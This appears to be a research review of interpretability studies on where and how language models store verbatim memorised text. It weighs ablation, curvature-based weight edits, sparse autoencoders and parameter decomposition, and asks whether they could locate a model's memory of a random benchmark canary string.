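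*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied verbatim recall in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers, using 442 passages that the model could continue for 50 tokens from a 50-token prompt. For each passage, the researchers computed the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Memorised passages had more of their gradient in the lower layers than other text did. When the researchers trained the model to forget these passages, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked better than changing all the weights and did less damage to other text. Changing a random 0.1% did not work.

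Head 2 in layer 1 stood out among the components. It attends mainly to rare tokens, which are useful cues for identifying a passage. In one example, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt shortened the recitation by 45 tokens. The head may therefore help the model recognise a passage without itself storing any of it.

*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that Chang and colleagues (2024) tested localisation methods by building two benchmarks, one of which has a known correct location. They found that the methods can identify neurons that contribute to a memorised sequence, but that removing those neurons often affects other memorised sequences. Shared storage could explain these side effects, but so could shared machinery for retrieving the sequences.

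Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, forced language models to memorise wrong labels in two chosen layers, then tried to find those layers with four methods. The methods that replaced or retrained layers were very accurate. A gradient-based method ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time, and for Pythia it was barely better than guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about gradient evidence in general, although Stoehr and colleagues used a different gradient measure and supported it with their forgetting experiment.

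In their main experiments, Dankers and Titov fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, with 15% of the labels changed at random. Altering any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two cases they examined most closely, they had to alter 7 to 10 layers to undo all of it. Which layers mattered most depended on the task, and deeper layers mattered more in tasks where the model generalised well. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have arisen because researchers studied different tasks.

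### Starting a recitation and continuing it

A model may need different components to begin reciting a memorised passage than to continue it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for a circuit for each task, using GPT-Neo 125M and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it had memorised perfectly. They shortened each prompt until the model no longer continued with the memorised text.

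One experiment, on how a recitation starts, paired each shortened prompt with a similar prompt from text that the model had not memorised. After the unmemorised prompt, the model's top choice was the token that would have started the recitation if added to the shortened prompt. Another experiment, on how a recitation continues, compared two versions of a shortened prompt, one ending with the memorised next token and the other with the token that the model preferred. The version with the memorised token led back to the memorised text, while the other led away from it.

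The researchers then swapped activations between the two prompts in a pair, but only along selected connections between the model's components. They scored each set of connections by its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the model's results on the two prompts and $m$ is its result when only the selected connections carry the difference. A score of 1 means that these connections account for the whole difference between the prompts. The researchers looked for the smallest set that scored at least 0.85. Of roughly 32,500 connections, 141 were enough for starting a recitation and just 14 for continuing one.

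The circuit for starting a recitation also worked for continuing one. Swapping activations along its 141 connections reduced how often the model chose the memorised token from 97% to about 13%, as much as swapping them along all the model's connections. The 14-connection circuit for continuing did much worse at starting, with a faithfulness of 0.41. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that can start a recitation can also sustain it, but that the reverse does not hold.

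The second half of that conclusion is too strong. A larger circuit for continuing, also with 141 connections, scored 0.73 on one version of the starting task and 0.53 on another. The difference remains when the circuits are the same size, but it is a difference of degree.

The 14-connection circuit could also be small simply because the two prompts in the continuing task differ only in their last token. Activations at every earlier position are identical, so the circuit only has to carry information about that last token to the output. If the model needs the rest of the passage to retrieve the next word, this comparison would miss much of how it does so. Lasy and colleagues were also sceptical of such a small circuit. When they set activations to zero or to an average instead of swapping them between paired prompts, both circuits performed poorly.

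The examples are also very different from random digits. Many are short biographies of athletes, and in one the start of the recitation depends on whether the model puts a full stop after "fencer" or continues with "who". A circuit that affects this choice might have more to do with how Wikipedia biographies are written than with memory. But stopping a recitation did transfer to other kinds of text. On web pages, swapping along the 14 connections reduced the share of memorised tokens that the model got right from 90.5% to 4.5%. Inducing recitation transferred less well, and raised the share only from 5.2% to 23.8%.

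Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger may give access to a more distributed store. This could reconcile their small circuits with evidence that memorisation is spread through the network, but they didn't locate the store.

### Weight directions that few texts use

One way to look for where a model stores memorised text is to sort its weights by how widely the model uses them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when its weights change in a given direction. Earlier work had found high curvature around memorised examples. This could happen if a model recalls a text through a precise arrangement of weights, because even a small change to them can then ruin the recall.

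Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many texts, which reverses the picture. Suppose that every text uses one direction in the weights, with a curvature of 1, and that only one text in 10,000 uses another, with a curvature of 100. The second direction is 100 times sharper for the text that needs it, but its average curvature is

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.01,$$

so on average it is 100 times flatter. Different memorised texts use different sharp directions, and each of these looks flat across the whole collection.

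A model has far too many weights for anyone to compute the curvature in every direction, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, they collected the activations $a$ going in and the gradients $g$ at its output over about 20 million tokens, and computed

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are directions in the input, and their eigenvalues $\mu_j$ measure how strongly typical text activates them. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are directions in the output, and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much the model's predictions depend on them. The matrix can then be written as

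$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

and the estimated curvature of each component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. Since the discarded components have the lowest curvature, they must make up at least 40% of all components, and probably far more.

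The edit changed the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. On a set of memorised passages from the training data, it reduced the share the model recited from 99.9% to 3.4%, counting a passage as recited only if the output matched 48 tokens. On a separate set of historical quotations, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method that trains the model on examples of what to forget reduced recitation to 6.0% on the memorised passages and 60.0% on the quotations.

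The edit had a cost. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between. On ordinary text it rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues also tested other abilities:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
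| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recall | 3–16% |

In one word problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as it had before the edit and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up as 220 instead of 260. The researchers can't say whether the model had memorised such sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that other tasks rarely need.

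The edit therefore seems to separate common computations from rare ones, which include more than memorised text. Results on facts are consistent with this. The edit barely affected accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy by 78% on one of the rarest, the name of a company's chief executive.

The table also makes the edit look more specific to verbatim recall than it is. A recitation fails if a single token is wrong. If each of 48 tokens had a 93% chance of surviving the edit, independently of the others, only $0.93^{48}$, or about 3%, of the passages would survive intact. A short sum gives the model far fewer chances to fail. The quotations needed only eight correct tokens, so their fall to 16.1% is better evidence of serious damage. If token errors are again independent, that score corresponds to losing about one token in five.

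A comparison in the paper also makes it less clear that curvature explains the edit's effect. The researchers removed the smallest components of $W$ itself, using a standard decomposition that requires no text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations survived, and perplexity was slightly lower than with the curvature edit. The curvature edit did better in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% for the decomposition.

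Some of the memorised text remained accessible after the edit. When the researchers varied the position of the prompt, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory.

Low average curvature would be expected for a random identifier if the model gives it a direction that no other text uses. But the model could also mix thousands of identifiers together in the same rarely used part of the weights. In either case, removing that whole part would stop the model from recalling any of them, so the experiment can't show whether each identifier has its own direction.

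### How training builds and erodes a memory

Eichin and colleagues studied when and where training affects memorised text. At each training step, they split the change in a text's error into contributions from different parts of the weight update. Each contribution has the form

$$I = -\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert \cos(\Phi, u),$$

where $\Phi$ is the text's own gradient, averaged over the step, and $u$ is one part of the update. The first factor measures how sensitive the text is to changes in the weights, and the second measures the size of the change. The cosine, which they call alignment, shows whether the change helps or hurts. If it is positive, the error on the text falls.

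They applied this to 128 sequences in each of several Pythia models, 32 from each of four groups. The model had memorised two of the groups, one of recited sequences and one of the rarer recollected ones, in Prashanth and colleagues' terms. The other two were comparison groups of sequences with similar numbers of copies that the model had not memorised. Pythia's developers did not save everything needed to reconstruct the original updates, so the researchers inserted the sequences into simulated training steps at saved checkpoints.

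In the 1-billion-parameter model, a sequence's gradient aligned more strongly with the update from its own copy if the model went on to memorise it. The average was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the comparison groups. (The optimiser rescales the change to each weight separately, so even a text's own update doesn't align with it perfectly.)

Updates from other text tended to raise the error on recited memorised sequences through most of training, but had little average effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a model keeps overwriting recited text and needs more copies to restore it, while recollected text is stored in a part of the weights that other updates barely change. This is close to what the data-point account would predict for a rare string.

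The recollected group is subject to a selection effect, though, because it includes only sequences that the final model memorised. It leaves out any sequence with few copies that other training overwrote. The results may explain how some rare sequences survive, but they don't show that rare sequences are usually stored where other training won't overwrite them.

Measurements from a checkpoint at step 10,000 also predicted which sequences were memorised. A simple classifier was 84.4% accurate using only each sequence's error and 90.6% accurate when it also had the decomposition, a difference of about eight of the 128 sequences.

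To test where recall happens, the researchers ranked the weights by how much they had helped the model learn the memorised sequences, then set the top ones to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing as little as 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens) stopped the recitations and only modestly worsened the model's performance on the comparison text. However, they chose the weights using the same 64 memorised sequences they tested the result on, so it isn't clear how well the removal would work on other memorised text.

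Their results also show that the apparent location of recall can depend on how it is measured. The memorised sequences' alignment with their own updates came mainly from the MLPs, but most of the individual weights the researchers removed were in attention layers. The embeddings received the largest updates, but removing embedding weights damaged both recall and predictions on ordinary text.

An even simpler intervention was to remove a single attention head. Without head 0 in layer 0, the 1-billion-parameter model reproduced only five of the 32 recited sequences and one of the 32 recollected ones, though it had failed on some of them even before the removal. The error on comparison text rose by about 0.25, which would be a 28% increase in perplexity if the error is in the usual natural-log units. This considerable general loss of performance could account for some of the failed recitations.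 The same search found no comparable head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, possibly because larger models have several heads that can serve the same function.

This head is at the very start of the network, where the model begins to combine information from different tokens. The heads that move information about athletes' first names to their surnames are also in Pythia's first two layers. Without such a head, later layers might still hold the memorised text but no longer receive the combination of tokens that retrieves it.

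Dentan and colleagues found that recalled text relies on higher layers, so they suggest that the low-layer head Stoehr and colleagues identified matters mainly for guessed text. But Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive sequences and still found the lower layers most involved. Some guessable text may have passed their filter. Dentan and Eichin's teams also measured different things, so the higher layers could show the most distinctive attention patterns during recall even if training had changed the lower layers more.

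### Removing most of the attention heads

A model can lose a large share of its heads without getting worse at predicting some kinds of text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested how removing heads affects recall. They gave each head a switch, kept all the weights fixed and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the error on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not use memorised passages to choose the heads. For comparison, they also removed the same number of heads at random, averaging the results over five attempts.

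| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| 32-extractable sequences before | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| After targeted removal | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| After random removal | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| WikiText perplexity before | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| After targeted removal | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| After random removal | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

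In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, the targeted removal cut the number of recited sequences by 91.5% and slightly improved the model's predictions on WikiText. Random removal cut recitation even further but wrecked the model's predictions. A model that can barely predict text will fail to recite it, so the number of remaining recitations is informative only alongside a measure of general ability.

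For GPT-2-XL, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 heads in one experiment and 558 in a second, but the paper reports the same random-removal counts for both at all three prompt lengths. At least one set is probably a mistake. The contrast in perplexity doesn't depend on those counts, and it also appears in the Pythia results.

The improvement on WikiText may also reflect greater specialisation in Wikipedia, because the researchers chose which heads to keep by their performance on other WikiText articles. The memorised passages came from other collections, and the paper gives no perplexity for ordinary text from those collections, so some of the lost recall could reflect poorer prediction of that kind of text.

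In the second experiment, the researchers chose the heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This selected different heads, but removing them also suppressed recall, leaving 1,133 sequences in GPT-2-XL. The researchers conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention heads. A more cautious interpretation is that recall needs many heads to work together, since none of these experiments tested whether the heads themselves contain the text.

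Many passages also seem to have remained partly accessible. After targeted removal, GPT-2-XL still recited 23% of its memorised sequences with 50-token prompts, compared with 8.5% with 32-token prompts, even though the longer test required it to match the next 50 tokens instead of 32. Longer prompts may have made up for some of the missing heads, although the two tests used somewhat different sequences.

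Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest a mechanism. On memorised text, attention heads more often put over 95% of their attention on a single token, and different heads more often focused on the same one. The model was also far more confident. In Pythia-2.8B, the top next token's score exceeded the runner-up's by 8.79 on average, making it roughly 6,600 times as likely, compared with a gap of 2.01 on other text. After the removal, the gap on memorised text fell to 3.60, or about 37 times as likely, while the gap on other text fell only to 1.86.

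The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Focused attention, agreement between heads and confidence all declined together, which doesn't show that one caused another. The study also had no comparison text as predictable as the memorised passages, and a model might focus its attention in the same way on any text it can predict easily.

### What ablation shows about storage

Ablation, the removal of part of a network, shows what recall depends on. Suppose a model recites identifiers in two steps: a head gathers the last eight digits, and an MLP uses them as a key to look up the next digit. Disabling the head would stop the model from reciting any identifier, although all the digits would still be in the MLP. Disabling the right part of the MLP might erase just one digit of one identifier, a much less impressive result, but only this result would be evidence of how the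 model stores a string.

This would also explain why researchers can stop recall in so many places. Removing an attention head in the first layer worked in one model, and editing MLPs about three-quarters of the way up worked in another. If recall is a chain of steps, disrupting any step will stop it, and a long exact recitation is especially easy to disrupt. These findings need not conflict, but they don't identify a single place where memories are stored.

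A head that all recall needs does not favour one account of random strings over the others. A detector for a particular string and a hash-and-lookup mechanism would both need earlier heads to bring the string's tokens together, and ordinary language modelling uses such heads all the time. If these experiments carry over to canaries, they suggest that researchers can find parts of the recall procedure, even where LawrenceC expects no interpretable features in the content.

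These findings may not carry over to canary strings, because none of the language-model studies planted random strings. Stoehr et al., Lasy et al. and Chowdhury et al. used memorised passages from ordinary training data, and Merullo et al. used both such passages and historical quotations. Eichin et al. excluded any sequence with more than five digits. That filter would have removed almost all random identifiers of 32 hexadecimal digits, which contain about 20 decimal digits on average.

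The random material in this research consists of labels. Maini and colleagues, Dankers and Titov, and Merullo and colleagues, in a separate experiment on image classifiers, all made networks memorise arbitrary labels. In the image experiment, the curvature edit reduced the share of memorised wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share of those images that the network labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The network had evidently learned general features that it could use once the memorised answer was gone. An identifier has no separate correct answer that such features could supply. It also contains 122 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 for choosing one of the nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10.

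Some of the proposed mechanisms may not work for random digits. An attention head that responds to rare tokens could help a model recognise the name of a benchmark, but it would help little in the middle of an identifier, where every digit is common. There, the model would have to rely on the combination of digits.

Maini and colleagues' retraining test could help show whether an attention head stores memorised text or only helps to retrieve it. Researchers could plant identifiers in a model's training data, find a head that the model needs to recite them, reset it, and retrain only that head on text without the identifiers. If the model could then recite them, they must have been stored elsewhere, and the head had only helped to retrieve them. If it could not, the result would be less clear, because the head might have learned to combine tokens in a way that no longer matched the stored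 keys.

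## Whether sparse autoencoders can find a feature for a single string

In the comment on *Fact Finding*, LawrenceC also proposed trying SAEs on memorised strings, mainly to confirm that the obvious approach would fail. A wide enough SAE would probably have a feature for Michael Jordan, but LawrenceC wasn't sure how an SAE could work in a one-off case with no internal structure, such as a canary. Nearly three years later, no one appears to have published an attempt.

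Two studies come close to answering this question. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to describe which training examples are memorised by reward models, which score the responses of other models. In one dataset, the examples that a model got right mainly because it had trained on them tended to have very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word. This shows what kind of example gets memorised, but not how the model stores any one of them. For *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022), researchers trained 100 small image networks, each with a different canary image, and recorded which neurons were active only when the canary's unique patch was present. They averaged the results over all the canaries, which would hide a neuron specific to one canary.

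### What the training objective rewards

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i\rVert\Big],$$

where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation $x$, the $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the strengths and directions of its features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty on active features. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

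Suppose that a canary adds a component of length $a$ to the activation, in a direction of its own, and that this happens at a fraction $p$ of the tokens in the SAE's training text. Without a dictionary entry for that direction, the error is $a^2$ each time. With an entry of length 1 and strength $f$, the cost is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, the entry therefore reduces the average loss by

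$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2.$$

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a fixed number of entries, so an entry for the canary competes with entries for every other pattern in the text. An equally strong pattern that is a million times as common reduces the total training loss a million times as much. The component specific to the canary may also be small, because entries for hexadecimal digits, identifiers and benchmark notices can already reconstruct most of the activation.

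### How large a dictionary a canary would need

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before an SAE has a feature for it. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and searched them for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each name, they took the five most active features, had Claude describe what activated them, and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept.

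In all three SAEs, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency exceeded roughly $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of "alive" features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million alive features.

A canary with 300 copies in 15 trillion tokens appears once every 50 billion tokens on average. By this rule, an SAE would need about 50 billion alive features for an even chance of having one for the canary, over 4,000 times as many as the largest of the three has. With 2,400 copies, the SAE would need about 6 billion. For an SAE with 12 million alive features to have the same chance, the corpus would need to contain about 1.25 million copies.

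These are extrapolations from common single words, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For example, if the feature stayed active throughout a 32-token identifier, we might count each copy 32 times, which would reduce 50 billion to about 1.6 billion, still about 130 times as many as the largest SAE had.

The SAE's training text would probably not contain the canary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used reference training sets of up to 500 million tokens. A random sample of that size has about a 1% chance of including any of the 300 copies. Training on more text would eventually bring in some copies, but everything else would increase in proportion, so there would be no more reason for a dictionary of the same size to include the canary.

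Even if an SAE learned a perfect canary detector, researchers would probably discard it. A sample of 10 million tokens has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing the canary, so the detector would almost certainly never activate on the sample and would count as dead.

A model may represent a string through a combination of features even if no single feature is dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. They also found features for positions in a list, regardless of what the list contained. Similarly, a feature for a benchmark's notice and a feature for the eleventh digit of an identifier could together specify a position in a particular canary.

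Researchers could replace a model's activations with an existing sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and check whether the model still recites a memorised string. If it does, the reconstructions preserve the information later layers use to recite it. The test is most informative in late layers, because reconstructions in an early layer could pass just by preserving the digits already in the context.

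A more direct approach is to add the canary to the SAE's training text. Under the $1/N$ rule, the canary would need to occur about 40 times in 500 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million alive features, and about 31,000 times for one with 16,000 alive features. This assumes that the rule depends on frequency in the SAE's training text rather than the model's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two frequencies, because they trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's training data.

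### What dictionaries learn in practice

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that SAEs for GPT-2 small are organised largely around common short sequences. In one widely used set, they estimate that 35 to 45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The SAEs also reconstructed rare tokens less accurately. Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table that supplies a starting vector for each token, to free the dictionary for other patterns. This might help with moderately rare concepts. But even if it freed half the dictionary, the $1/N$ rule suggests it would only halve the required frequency, and a canary is thousands of times too rare.

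Large dictionaries can isolate fairly specific combinations of words. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for features that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase, compared with close to 0% for individual neurons.

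Many of the features in a dictionary may owe more to chance than to the model, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had one that closely matched both its input and output directions:

| Features in the dictionary | Shared between runs | Shared and matching a single neuron |
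|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Only about 2% of the features in the largest dictionary were shared across runs, and almost half of those matched a single MLP neuron. In one type of transcoder, many of the features that didn't match neurons had stayed close to their random starting directions. Someone who finds a canary feature in one run should therefore check whether it reappears in others. If it does and it matches a neuron, a direct search of the neurons could have found it without a dictionary.

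Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but only 2% of features closely matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model with known units to test whether dictionaries recover the units a model uses. They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. Each active neuron adds a known vector to the MLP's output. In the layer they tested, the average cosine similarity between these vectors and their closest matches in the dictionary was 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for an SAE. The SAE did worse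 even though the output was a sparse sum of vectors, as SAEs assume.

This makes transcoders look like the better tool for memorised strings. If an MLP stores a key and a value for each digit, a transcoder has to model both, whereas an SAE trained on the output sees only the values. But the test did not include rare memories. During training, Korznikov and colleagues reset any neuron that was active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million, which they describe as standard practice for SAEs. Applying the same rule to a dictionary would erase any canary detector that training produced.

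### When the dictionary does the memorising

Adding enough copies of the canary to the SAE's training text would probably give the SAE an entry for it, but that entry might reveal nothing about the model's memory. Any text produces a characteristic set of activations, even in a model that has never trained on it. If a string occurs 31,000 times in the SAE's training text, so do similar activations. An entry for them reduces the SAE's loss whether or not the model can recite the string, so the entry would reflect the SAE's own memorisation of the string. The search for memorised handwritten digits had a similar problem, because the images that stood out in a trained network also stood out in an untrained one.

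Removing the entry while the model reproduces the string is a better test. But as with attention heads, removal could stop the model from reproducing the string without damaging the memory, for instance if the entry represents the last few digits.

A feature can also contribute to recall without being essential to it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active for only one token in the vocabulary, so there is little doubt about what each represents. Removing one lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In one family of SAEs, however, the token almost always recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank, which suggests that other features carried much of the same information. The same could be true of a canary's feature.

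### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights rather than its activations. The method of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where each part responds to one input direction, $V_c$, and produces one output direction, $U_c$. An associative memory stores a key and its value in exactly this form, so in the ideal case each stored pair would be one part. The sum can contain more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

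The parts have to add up to the original weights, and the model should need as few of them as possible for each input. A second network estimates which parts matter for a given input. The method then removes the others, fully or partially, in the most damaging combination it can find. If the output barely changes, the model didn't need them for that input. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into mostly interpretable parts, and changed how it predicts emoticons by editing one part by hand.

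Decomposing a model's weights has one advantage over SAEs for rare strings. An SAE can lack a feature for a string, but the parts of a decomposition must add up to the full weights, so they have to include whatever stores it. But if the string never appears in the text used for the decomposition, there is no evidence of which weights belong to it. Those weights could end up scattered among unrelated parts, or in a remainder that is assumed to be unimportant for every input.

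Nobody seems to have tried parameter decomposition on memorised strings. The first version, from the post *attribution based parameter decomposition*, largely separated the mechanisms in toy networks but needed a lot of tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces a more stable version and lists the mechanisms of memorisation as a subject for future work. Christensen and Smith (2025) applied that version to a toy transformer and to GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The curvature edit in *From Memorization to Reasoning*, by Merullo and colleagues, also works on weights, but it removes many rarely used directions at once instead of isolating the ones for a single string.

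Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two extensions that would suit canaries. One is to run the decomposition on a narrow set of texts, which could be a canary and the text around it. The other is to decompose only the change in weights that fine-tuning produces. If the model learned to recite a canary during fine-tuning, that change must contain the information.

### An experiment with matched models

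To distinguish what the model memorised from what the dictionary memorised, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they trained on the strings. The Hubble models come in such pairs, but two long training runs can differ for many reasons. It would be cleaner to continue training two copies of one checkpoint on the same text in the same order, except that one copy would get a few hundred random identifiers, repeated different numbers of times, where the other would get ordinary passages of the same length. *Unmasking the Secret Code* uses a similar design, replacing ordinary examples with canaries to keep the amount of training fixed. It also varies whether the canaries come early, late, in a cluster or throughout training, which would be worth copying because the timing affects how much a model retains.

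The researchers would then train SAEs and transcoders on both models, using the same text for each and several random starts. This text should contain the planted identifiers often enough to satisfy the $1/N$ rule, along with an equal number of identifiers that neither model trained on. For comparison, a second set of dictionaries would train on text without any of the identifiers. A feature for a particular identifier would mean different things in different conditions:

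| | String in the dictionary's training text | String left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on the string** | Could reflect the model's memory or the dictionary's | Good evidence of the model's memory, but unlikely to appear |
| **Model did not train on the string** | The dictionary memorised it | Probably a chance match |

The most useful comparison is between the two rows of the first column. If 80% of the planted identifiers have a reproducible feature in the model that can recite them and 78% have one in the control, the features are almost no evidence of memorisation. If only 10% have one in the control, most of the features in the first model probably depend on what it learned.

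Researchers should choose the candidate features using some of the documents that contain an identifier and test them on others, unlike Eichin and colleagues, who used the same sequences for both. Removing a candidate should lower the probability of its own identifier's digits, measured one at a time. It should have little effect on:

- other planted identifiers with the same number of copies;
- an unfamiliar identifier that the model is copying from the prompt, which requires handling digits but not recalling them;
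- ordinary text.

Changing the prompt would show what activates the feature. It might activate on the benchmark's notice even when the digits are wrong, or on the right digits in an unrelated document. A feature that activates on the notice alone would help the model recognise the request but wouldn't explain how the model retrieves the digits.

Researchers could also use the control model to test what the direction represents, by adding the direction to the control's activations just before a digit. If the control then predicts the right digit, the direction probably represents the digit itself. If only the model trained on the string predicts it, the direction is more likely a key that this model's later layers have learned to turn into a digit.

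If the data-point account is right, many identifiers should have a feature that passes these tests, reappears across random starts and is missing from the control. If removing any single feature has little effect, the researchers could remove groups of features, since the memory might be spread over many of them or have backups. Finding nothing even then would be stronger evidence against separate directions than a failed search with an ordinary SAE, because this SAE would have had enough examples to learn them. It would still not rule out a memory that works by cancellation.

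## What unexplained recall means for efforts to understand models

If all these searches fail, a model's recall of a canary may be a lookup with nothing inside it to interpret. That would matter little for the canary itself, because nobody needs to know why a 7 follows a 3 in a random identifier. How much it limits our understanding of the model depends on what else the model stores in the same way.

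### Reasoning that uses recalled facts

In a comment, LawrenceC hopes that no "interesting" cognition depends in large part on uninterpretable memorisation. If so, researchers might be able to recognise the circuits that use facts, even if they couldn't say how a model builds up a fact or list all the facts it uses. For example, a model planning a rail journey from memory might recall the departure times in a way that researchers can't interpret, but compare the connections in a way they can follow. They could then check whether it favours one train company without knowing how it recalls that a train leaves at 9:14.

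LawrenceC likens this to an older argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The argument distinguished top-level reasoning, which people can interpret, from reasoning in subsystems, which they can't. One example was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that combines neural networks with a search through possible moves. The search and the program's training against itself explain most of its performance, even if its networks stay opaque. But AlphaGo's programmers wrote the search themselves, whereas researchers studying a language model would first have to work out how to separate lookup from reasoning.

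There may be no clean boundary between memorisation and general computation. The weight edit by Merullo and colleagues removed most verbatim recall and left logical reasoning almost intact, which supports the hope of separating the two, but it also damaged arithmetic. If a model does arithmetic partly from memory, someone who understands only the circuits that use the recalled results can't predict which sums it will get wrong.

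### Early layers as a black box

After the athlete study, the Google DeepMind researchers similarly recommended treating the early MLP layers as a black box that produces a "multi-token embedding". A model's ordinary embedding table has a vector for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens, and researchers study what those vectors represent without looking for a mechanism behind the table. The early layers would do the same job for names that span several tokens. Given "Michael Jordan", they would produce a vector with a component for each of his attributes, such as playing basketball. Researchers would study those components and how later layers use them.

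The researchers expect to lose little by this because they think most of the computation that matters for safety happens in the middle and late layers. The early vectors at an athlete's name also hardly depend on the text before it, so looking up facts seems to be all the early MLPs can be doing there. The early MLPs have far more possible inputs than a real embedding table, since 50,000 tokens can form 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. The researchers avoid this problem by considering only the names of known entities.

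The advice is more useful for studying how models recall facts about athletes than how they recall canary strings. Later layers can choose among many facts about Jordan, but looking up the next digit of an identifier produces only that digit. Treating the lookup as a black box would therefore leave little that is specific to the string to study.

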